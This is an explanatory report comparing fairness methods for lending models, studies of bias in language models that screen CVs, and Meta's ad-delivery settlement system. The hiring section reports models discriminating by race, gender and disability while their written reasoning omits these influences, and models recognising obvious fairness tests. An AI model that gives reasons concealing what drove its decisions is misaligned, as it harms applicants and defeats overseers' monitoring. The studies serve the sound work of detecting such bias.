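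Correction did better in other respects. It added little running time and was less affected by errors in the training data, which often caused the earlier interventions to miss their fairness targets. However, changing only a person's sex or race altered the decision more often under correction, as expected of a rule that uses the group directly.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached the opposite conclusion on accuracy. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on data from the 2018 American Community Survey. They measured each model's distance from equalized odds as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true-positive or the false-positive rate.

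Constrained and ordinary models are hard to compare because they differ in both accuracy and fairness. Suppose an ordinary model X is 80% accurate with a 20-point difference between groups, and a constrained model Y is 77% accurate with a 5-point difference. Neither is better on both counts. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocess" Y by keeping its scores but choosing new cut-offs for each group, aiming only for accuracy. If this raises Y's accuracy to 79%, its scores are still slightly worse than X's. One would then expect X, once corrected to a 5-point difference, to be more accurate than the original Y.

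Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model, and Cruz and Hardt prove why. If a score of 70% means a 70% chance of repayment in every group, the cut-off with the lowest expected loss is the same for all groups:

cut-off = loss from a wrong approval / (loss from a wrong approval + loss from a wrong rejection).

The best cut-off for approving a loan is a 50% chance of repayment if a default costs as much as turning away a good borrower, and 80% if a default costs four times as much. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that match the chance of repayment within each group, so separate cut-offs for each group do not improve accuracy.

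For each prediction task, the experiment had five steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data. These came from 20 combinations of a model type and a fairness method (or none), with 50 random settings for each.
2. Unprocess all 1,000 on a separate 20% of the data.
3. Select the single most accurate model, ignoring fairness.
4. Correct that model to every tolerance from zero upwards, in steps of 1 point.
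5. Compare the corrected versions with the original 1,000 models on the last 20% of the data.

For step 4, they wrote a program that finds the most accurate cut-offs for a given tolerance, usually within seconds once it has the scores. Earlier software generally enforced exact equality, which puts correction at a disadvantage because it can require some random decisions. In one of their examples, a tolerance of 5 points removed the need for randomness.

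The corrected versions of the one selected model matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. This held for all five census tasks, with four racial groups and with two, and for a survey of medical spending.

The selected model was not always an ordinary one, though:

| Census task | People in the data | Training method of the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
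| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Ordinary |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Data altered to remove correlations with race |
| Moving home | 0.6 million | Reductions method, grid version |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Data altered to remove correlations with race |

In three of the five tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt interpret this to mean that the method found more accurate scores, perhaps because some fairness methods use much more computing time. A lender should therefore try such methods when searching for a good score, even if it plans to correct the result afterwards.

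Some of the tests were also easy. With two racial groups, the most accurate model was already within 10 points of equalized odds in four tasks, and within 1 point in two of those. The tests with four groups are more informative. On the income task, the most accurate model was 38 points from equalized odds with four groups, compared with 16 points with two.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably that Islam and colleagues applied the equalized-odds correction of Hardt, Price and Srebro to the model's yes-or-no decisions, whereas Cruz and Hardt used scores. Without scores, an overlay has to choose at random which decisions to reverse.

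An overlay loses less accuracy if it can reverse borderline approvals instead of random ones. As a rough example, suppose it has to reverse 60 approvals among 1,000 applicants in group A. If it chooses them at random, and approved applicants repay 85% of the time on average, each reversal lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The total expected loss is 42 correct decisions, or 4.2 percentage points of accuracy in that group. If it can choose borderline applicants who repay 55% of the time, each reversal loses only 0.1, for a total of 0.6 points.

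This can't be the whole explanation, because only two of the three corrections in the 2022 comparison reversed decisions at random, while the third chose cases near the cut-off. The quality of the scores also differed. Islam and colleagues corrected logistic regression, but the best models in Cruz and Hardt's study were all gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and tend to do well on tables of data. Theory predicts that correction loses less as the score improves.

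The data sets differed too. The German data left only 300 people for testing, so at an accuracy of about 70% the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same people removes only some of this noise. Cruz and Hardt avoided both COMPAS and the German data, citing measurement problems in COMPAS and coding problems in the German records that make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Yet the 2022 comparison used sex as the protected attribute in the German data.

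On a small test set, a model can look better or worse by chance. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, evaluated the same model on two random samples of COMPAS and plotted the fairness gap against accuracy. One curve looked clearly worse than the other between 62 and 66% accuracy. They recommend confidence intervals around the whole curve, so that an auditor calls a method inferior only if its results fall outside them.

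On balance, Cruz and Hardt's result is the better guide for a lender with good scores, a large tabular dataset and permission to use the protected attribute in each decision. The 2022 result more closely fits a lender whose vendor supplies only decisions.

A more recent benchmark shows why methods should be compared at the same level of fairness before they are ranked. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic records generated to reveal very little about any real individual. The reductions method was the only form of constrained training that consistently improved fairness. It improved fairness less than correcting outputs did, but largely preserved the models' usefulness. Without a step like unprocessing, this could mean that constrained training loses less usefulness at the same level of fairness, or only that it left a larger gap between groups.

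### When correction widens the gap

A correction can also fail because someone fitted it badly. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the threshold correction from the Fairlearn library to 21 models. They came from eight evaluations in fields such as lending, education and criminal justice, though two of the evaluations used the same data. The results depended on the approval gap before correction:

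| Gap before correction | Models | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Four of the five failures in the top row came from groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and the fifth had a different cause. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, so one or two people in a small group could determine the result. The COMPAS test set, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap in all four cases.

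The fifth failure was a model that predicted students' results in mathematics from 395 records. It had memorised its training data almost perfectly, and Narla had chosen the cut-offs using that same data. The gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points on new students. When Narla chose the cut-offs using records not used in training, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

The failures in the bottom row were small. For example, one model's gap in loans to farm businesses rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Some of this may be chance, but there was also little gap for a correction to reduce.

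Narla's results for Lending Club, an online lender, show that a good fairness figure can be misleading. Before correction, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97. But the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. If the lender refused everyone predicted to default, low-income borrowers would be much worse off than before. Narla's software had also switched to a measure of accuracy that gives defaulters and repayers equal weight. This contributed to the rise, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the correction.

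### Training a model that will be corrected later

A lender that trains its own model can prepare it for correction using Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, a training method that Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) present in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. The method lets the lender choose or change the permitted approval gap after training.

The method relies on a result about how the distribution of scores affects the accuracy gained by allowing a small gap. Suppose a gap of zero requires a cut-off of 60% in group A, while accuracy alone would put it at 50%. The lender then rejects people in A whose chance of repaying is between 50 and 60%. If it later accepts a small gap, it can lower the cut-off slightly and approve those just below 60%. Approving someone with a 58% chance of repaying adds an expected 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 correct decisions,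 compared with only 0.02 for someone with a 51% chance. So accuracy recovers fastest when the scores between 50 and 60% are concentrated near 60%.

Sakata and Fukuchi train a neural network in two parts. The later layers learn only to predict the outcome. The earlier layers learn a representation of each case that supports accurate predictions and moves scores in the critical range towards the fairest cut-off. After training, a quick search finds the cut-off for each group that keeps the gap within the lender's tolerance.

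They compared the method with ordinary training followed by correction, and with two methods, EPO and FairBiNN, that include fairness in the training objective and need a new model for each setting. Each method produced results at ten settings, and the researchers repeated everything five times. The figures below summarise accuracy and the approval gap over all ten settings, and higher is better:

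| Data and prediction | EPO | FairBiNN | Ordinary training, then correction | Guidance to Fairest-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: is the face labelled attractive? | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace: is the person 30 or older? | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Adult: high income? | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS: reoffending? | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The new method scored higher than ordinary training followed by correction on all four data sets, though on Adult the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. FairBiNN scored highest on UTKFace and COMPAS but produced poor models at some settings. On a second measure, which penalises such models, the new method did best on every data set.

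The results partly support Cruz and Hardt. On Adult, a table of census data, ordinary training followed by correction beat both methods that build fairness into training. On the photographs of UTKFace it did worse than both, which fits Cruz and Hardt's warning that they had tested only tables. COMPAS is also a table but doesn't follow this pattern, though it is small and its results varied widely between runs.

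Sakata and Fukuchi tested only the approval gap, with two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and left equalized odds to future work. The method also has to be applied during training, so it doesn't help a lender that buys a finished model.

### Refitting a correction and retraining a model

Refitting a correction is much faster than retraining a constrained model. On the CelebA photographs, Sakata and Fukuchi needed about 0.05 seconds to find new cut-offs for a different tolerance. FairBiNN took 37 minutes to train a new model for each setting, and EPO took 76 minutes. At these speeds, a lender comparing ten settings would need over six hours with FairBiNN. Sakata and Fukuchi's method would need one 50-minute training run and a fraction of a second to find the cut-offs.

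The difference in running time is smaller when both approaches have to train a model from scratch. On census data, Taturyan and colleagues found that the reductions method took about 116 seconds, while training an ordinary model and correcting its outputs took about 8. Cruz and Hardt found that the reductions method took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training, but that FairGBM, a constrained version of gradient-boosted trees, took only a little longer. The time saved by correcting outputs therefore depends on which constrained method is the alternative, and it may not matter to a lender with a small dataset.

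Taufiq and colleagues also avoid retraining, by training one network that takes the desired balance between accuracy and fairness as an additional input. They say this reduces the computation at least tenfold, but the approach had the lowest score on all four data sets in Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison.

When the applicants change, the wait for new data may matter more than computing time. Within weeks, a lender can refit the cut-offs that correct the approval gap, but it may wait years for the repayment outcomes it needs to retrain the model. New cut-offs don't make outdated scores accurate, though. If a recession changes which borrowers default, the lender can close the gap by refitting and still lend to the wrong people.

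### Models tested in another place or year

Census data also let researchers constrain a model in one place and test it in another. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Frances Ding and colleagues, introduced the prediction tasks that Cruz and Hardt later used. It also reports experiments on how the effect of fairness methods differs between US states, and on shifts between places and years.

Taturyan and colleagues applied the idea to both constrained training and correction. They trained models to predict high income from 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states, where between 68 and 95% of residents were white. Every method in the table except ordinary training aimed for a gap of at most 1 point between racial groups, and no model received a person's race when making a prediction. The researchers also tested their own method and the Seldonian method of Giguere and colleagues, both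 designed with drift in mind. The gaps are averages over the 11 states:

| Method | Approval gap | Accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.2 points | 75.1% | 8.1 points | 75.1% |
| Constrained training (reductions method) | 7.9 points | 76.0% | 3.6 points | 76.3% |
| Correction | 4.0 points | 75.3% | 5.7 points | 75.4% |
| Taturyan and colleagues' method | 5.2 points | 76.4% | 2.2 points | 76.5% |
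| Giguere and colleagues' method | 0.6 points | 65.1% | 0.3 points | 64.0% |

Both constrained training and correction reduced the gaps, but neither brought them close to 1 point. Correction left a smaller approval gap than constrained training but a larger equal-opportunity gap. The difference in the equal-opportunity gap is smaller than the correction's variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't clearly favor either method. It also doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to the move, since these figures cover only the new states and some of the gap may already have existed in California.

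Only the Seldonian method met the target, but it lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy. In at least one state, its overall rate of favourable predictions was also 40 points from the intended level. A lender could hardly use such a model, despite its tiny gap.

In a mild test over time, Cruz and Hardt trained and corrected models on medical survey data from 2015 and early 2016, then tested them on a later group of respondents from 2016. Correction again matched or beat the alternatives, but the margins of error were wide and a year is a short period.

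The effect of drift also depends on the fairness measure. Suppose a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. If half of each group would repay, the approval rate in each is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. If the share who would repay in group B then falls to 40%, B's approval rate drops to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%. The groups' approval rates now differ by 6 points, although equalized odds still holds. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies changes of this kind and proposes corrections for the new population. It also warns practitioners against using such a change as an excuse to dismiss concerns that have other causes.

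### Recorded outcomes and live decisions

All these accuracy figures are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. Suppose 500 people in group B would repay on fair terms, but 50 of them default because a previous lender charged them unfairly high interest. According to the records, a model that approves all 500 makes 50 errors, while one that learns to reject those 50 makes none. Reducing the gap then seems to lower accuracy, although part of the loss comes from the unfair treatment reflected in the data.

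*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) tested this explanation by altering data to resemble a world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. In its simulations, where the fair outcomes were known, making a model fairer no longer reduced its predictive performance. The same held for altered US mortgage data. But nobody can observe the fair outcomes for real mortgages, so the mortgage result depends on the paper's assumptions about what caused the differences between groups. If a difference has another cause, the altered data may hide a real risk of default.

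The census data also include everyone's outcome and race, which a lender's records often lack. And the census models don't influence who appears in the next year's data, whereas a lender's decisions affect credit records and who applies again.

Narla's study comes closest to testing a monitor. The monitor adds up the amounts by which successive measurements of the gap exceed 11 points, and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 14 points sets off the alarm at the fourth measurement. Narla simulated drift by gradually moving each corrected model 60% of the way back to its original gap. Nine of the 21 models set off the alarm almost immediately, because correction had not brought their gaps below 10 points. Five set it off seven or eight measurements after the drift began, and seven never did. One of those seven reached a gap of about 13 points, but not for long enough to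 set off the alarm.

Because Narla chose the size of the drift, these results show how the alarm behaves but not how often deployed models drift. They also cover only corrected models. None of the experiments above used live applicants to compare a model trained under a constraint with an ordinary model under a monitor, so a lender can't use them to determine which would wrongly refuse fewer people.

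## Experiments with language models that screen job applicants

The models in the experiments above make predictions from tables, with a column for race or sex that the organisation can delete, constrain or use for a correction. Employers now also use language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to read whole CVs and recommend whom to interview. A CV has no column for race, but the applicant's name, college, clubs or second language may suggest it.

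Removing names from CVs is not enough to stop language models from discriminating. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could still identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, inferring ethnicity from languages alone and gender from hobbies and activities. In head-to-head comparisons, versions that suggested a Chinese man did best on average, and those that suggested an Indian candidate did worst. Across 18 models, the gap in win rate between a model's best-treated and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. These versions were deliberately stereotypical (some mentioned volunteering at a mosque), so most real CVs would reveal less. But deleting every such detail would also remove information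 an employer may have good reason to use, such as membership of a robotics club.

An employer usually can't retrain a model it has bought, so it can't add a built-in constraint. It can write instructions against discrimination into the prompt, monitor the model's written reasoning, or test the model repeatedly with applicants' names changed. If the employer has access to the model's internals, it can also edit the model's calculations while the model runs.

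### Changing only the name

The name-swap test copies field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications. It applies the two-query test described earlier to many CVs, changing only the name within each pair. The gap is then

gap = (pairs in which only the first candidate succeeds − pairs in which only the second does) / all pairs.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 such pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024). If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions would divide about evenly, and a division this uneven would practically never occur by chance.

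Pairing makes the test sensitive because the two candidates in each pair have the same qualifications, and only 5.8% of the pairs led to different decisions. If the model had instead judged unrelated Black and White candidates and approved about half of them, measuring the gap equally precisely would have taken almost nine times as many decisions.

The tester also doesn't need to know any real applicant's race, but the test measures only the effect of the name. A model that gave names no weight but scored one college's alumni higher would pass, even if this caused a large approval gap among real applicants. The employer has to monitor its actual decisions to find that gap.

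### Instructions in the prompt

Earlier studies had found that a few sentences telling a model not to discriminate could remove bias in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether this still worked when the prompt described a real employer. They took 111 real CVs from people in information technology and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four whose weights anyone can download (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, and Gemma 3 in two sizes).

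Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning against both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement on equal opportunity

The main results are averages over all four instructions. In the simple setting, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's text, Mistral's gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in these averages was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, although two of the instructions explicitly warned against favouring any group. Deleting the passages about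 diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap with Meta's text, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues likewise found that asking for an explanation did not reliably improve fairness. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and the average difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head comparisons.

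Differences in acceptance rates may explain part of the change, though the experiment did not isolate their effect. In the simple setting, the four downloadable models accepted between 86 and 95% of candidates. A model that accepts nearly everyone makes few borderline decisions that a name could change. In the realistic setting, acceptance rates were between 40 and 83%, which left more room for a gap. An employer should therefore test its instructions with its own vacancy text and at the acceptance rate it intends to use.

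### What the written reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks also examined the reasoning that the commercial models wrote where a gap appeared. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the candidate's apparent identity reversed the decision for 63 CVs, and again none of the reasoning mentioned the candidate's race or gender as a factor.

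One of these CVs was from an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the CV had the name Tamika Williams, the model's reasoning described the candidate's skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it cited the military background and lack of experience at modern technology companies, and recommended rejection. Either explanation is plausible alone, so a person reading just one would have no reason to suspect bias.

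Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such unmentioned influences. They used the same collection of CVs, added loan and university applications, and tested seven models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
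3. The tested model judges both versions, and a statistical test determines whether the attribute shifts its decisions.
4. Another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute. If it does so in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, the procedure doesn't count the influence as unmentioned.

In the hiring test, five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had one for Black candidates, with effects of about 3 to 5 points. The procedure also found that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish, an influence the earlier study had not looked for. In the loan test, stating that the applicant belonged to a minority rather than a majority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points, but the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. When the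 researchers gave a model hidden biases, the procedure detected 85% of them.

Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, as its reasoning mentioned race in 67.5% of ordinary responses for one race-related attribute, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a characteristic doesn't prove that it affected the decision. In some loan cases, Grok's reasoning mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant. A monitor that searches the reasoning for references to race could therefore miss a real preference in GPT-4.1 and raise a false alarm about Grok.

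A monitor of outcomes can catch a bias that a monitor of explanations misses, because it counts decisions and does not rely on the reasons given for them. Comparing the paired decisions was enough to find Claude's 63 reversals. An explanation monitor still has one advantage: it can flag an openly discriminatory reason in a single decision, without waiting for data to accumulate. But finding no such reason is weak evidence that the model is fair. Overseeing AI systems in general may also become harder as they grow more capable, a possibility that the UK AI Security Institute examines in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

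### Editing the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Karvonen and Marks looked for directions that correspond to race and gender, then removed the differences along them. For race, the procedure at each layer is:

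1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual amount of variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find each group's average position along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a real CV, move every activation *v* to that midpoint:

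*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) × *u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along *u*. If the group averages lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 then moves to 2, and its components in directions perpendicular to *u* stay the same. The edit does the same for gender. A simpler version, which set the position to zero, severely impaired the Gemma 3 models.

Like a correcting overlay, the edit leaves the trained weights unchanged, but it doesn't require the applicant's group because it moves every application to the same midpoint. When Karvonen and Marks added alumni groups from historically Black or mainly White universities to anonymous CVs, the models favoured the CVs that mentioned historically Black universities. The edit reduced this preference even though its directions came from invented scenarios rather than college names, which suggests that the models had been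 inferring race from the college.

The gaps that remained were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit had side effects, however. The table gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and interview rates in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
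| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the last row. With equally many candidates in each group, closing a 12-point gap by moving one group to the other's rate changes the average by only 6 points. Gemma 3 12B's average rose by 13.5, so the edit also made the model more lenient. Mistral became stricter. If its 11-point gap comes from the same runs as these rates, it selected about 45% of Black and 34% of White candidates before the edit and about 33% of both afterwards, so the edit closed the gap by levelling down.

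The edit also requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the downloadable models. An employer that sends CVs to a vendor's model over the internet would need the vendor to apply it. Someone with such access could also look for warning signs like those in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which found internal signals that influence hiring and differ between groups even where the decisions do not directly show a difference.

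### Later tests and newer models

Gao and colleagues found bias in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks did, but with smaller gaps. Of the thirteen models released since 2024, nine favoured Black candidates, by at most 3 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no significant gap. These tests included the company's name and location but no text about its culture.

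The later stage of training, which adapts models to human preferences, appears to be a major cause of unequal treatment. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this stage. The training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across the 20 fully trained models in the study, disabled candidates succeeded 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates. General training in good behaviour is therefore no substitute for a built-in constraint. A test that covered only race and sex would have missed the disability penalty.

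Two tests of more recent models found no clear effect of names. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some when ranking them together. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It did not appear, and none of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White candidates was 0.2 points. A candidate's place in the list mattered at least about as much as race. When a request contained four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models always ranked them equally. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, 89% of their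 answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. Such an obvious test reveals little about ordinary decisions, so the study relied on less obvious ones for its ranking results.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, also found that names had no significant effect on the scores and rankings from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. But when the same CVs were run repeatedly, Luna's usual five-person shortlists lost an average of 30% of their candidates, and Sol's lost 18%. An employer that ran each version of a CV only once could mistake this variation for bias, or miss a real bias because of it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) similarly warns that some models appear less biased mainly because their ratings are unstable. A useful test therefore runs each version several times.

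Neither study directly contradicts Karvonen and Marks, because neither combined a company's own text with an instruction to be highly selective. They do show that a gap measured on a 2025 model may not apply to its successor, so an employer has to repeat the test when the vendor updates the model.

The result also depends on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, mostly older or smaller ones, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The estimates were on average 1 to 2.8% higher for the male versions, whether the prompt described the evaluator as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Some of the difference came from wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect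 of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the difference. In Gao and colleagues' callback tests, by contrast, no model released since 2024 significantly favoured men. An employer that uses a model both to choose candidates and to propose salaries therefore needs to test each use separately.

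## Deployed systems: advertising, recruitment search and lending

The experiments described so far used stored records or invented CVs, but some overlays act on live decisions. The best documented is the Variance Reduction System, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built to settle a US government lawsuit over housing advertisements. Meta kept the models that predict who will respond to an ad and added this correcting overlay, which adjusts the ad's bids while the campaign runs.

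### How a neutral ad reaches a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook sets a budget and describes an audience, such as adults who live near a certain city. Meta's software then chooses which of these people see the ad. As Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain, each chance to show a user an ad leads to an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The winner is the ad with the highest

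total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta's software usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget. If the software predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad, the ad will win more of the auctions to reach men, even though the advertiser asked to reach everyone.

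*Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a study by the advocacy group Upturn and Northeastern University that ran several job ads with identical targeting. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, while those for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black.

Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Meta first tried removing targeting options related to protected attributes from housing ads. As in the lending example, removing inputs was not enough, and Meta later acknowledged that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw an ad.

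In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled at the same time. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics when they chose who saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed, and agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to develop the Variance Reduction System.

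### Measure, compare, adjust

The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the eligible people who have seen this ad. The system works with shares of impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad.

The system also measures the eligible audience by impressions, so people who see more ads count for more. Suppose 600 women and 400 men fit the targeting, and in the past month each woman saw 50 ads and each man 100. Women are 60% of the people but account for only 30,000 of the 70,000 impressions. Their eligible share is therefore 43%, and the system will aim to give them that share of the new ad's impressions.

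Once an advertiser has declared that an ad is for housing, employment or credit, the system runs as a loop:

1. Meta begins to deliver the ad in the usual way.
2. When enough people have seen it, the system counts impressions by group. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and address. It also adds random noise to the counts, to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race.
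3. It compares each group's share of these impressions with its eligible share.
4. For each further chance to show the ad, a machine-learning module decides whether to raise or lower the bid, which the system does by applying a multiplier.
5. The system measures again and continues until the campaign ends.

For example, a housing ad might have a bid of 2, an estimated action rate of 3% for a certain user and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so it loses to a rival ad with a value of 0.08. If the user probably belongs to a group that has seen too little of the ad, the system might apply a multiplier of 1.5 to the bid. The total value then rises to 3 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the housing ad wins.

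The module never receives the user's race or sex. Its inputs are an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the user, and the latest measurement of the difference between the audiences. To shift delivery towards a group, it has to use whatever information about group membership the embedding contains. It therefore uses some proxies to correct the effect of others, much as the reductions method used the area to close the lender's approval gap.

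Unlike a fairness shield, the system can't guarantee that every run stays within a limit, because a multiplier only changes an ad's chances of winning an auction against other advertisers. So the settlement sets targets for the percentage of ads that must stay within a limit.

### What the targets allow

The measure of difference is called variance, though it is not the variance of ordinary statistics. For each ad,

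variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. That is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience.

With a variance of 10%, men in this example see the ad only two thirds as often as women, relative to their eligible shares. That would fall short of the four-fifths guideline for US employers. A variance of 5% would just meet it, with a ratio of 45/55, or about 0.82.

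Small groups have even less protection. The system sorts people into four racial categories: white, Black, Hispanic and other. Suppose their eligible shares are 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%, and their delivered shares are 70%, 0%, 20% and 10%. No Black user has seen the ad, but the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%, which is within the looser of the settlement's two limits.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets that rose during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The table shows the percentage of housing ads that had to stay within each limit, and the percentage that did, among ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

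| Limit on variance | Target for early 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Target since December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets apply to the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions. If Meta misses a target, it must explain the likely cause and its remedy. The parties may start a dispute procedure only after two failures in a row, and that procedure can end in court.

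### What the reviewer could check

The results in the table come from Meta's own reports, which the consulting firm Guidehouse verified as an outside reviewer. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The agreement excluded any firm that had already worked for either side in the matter.

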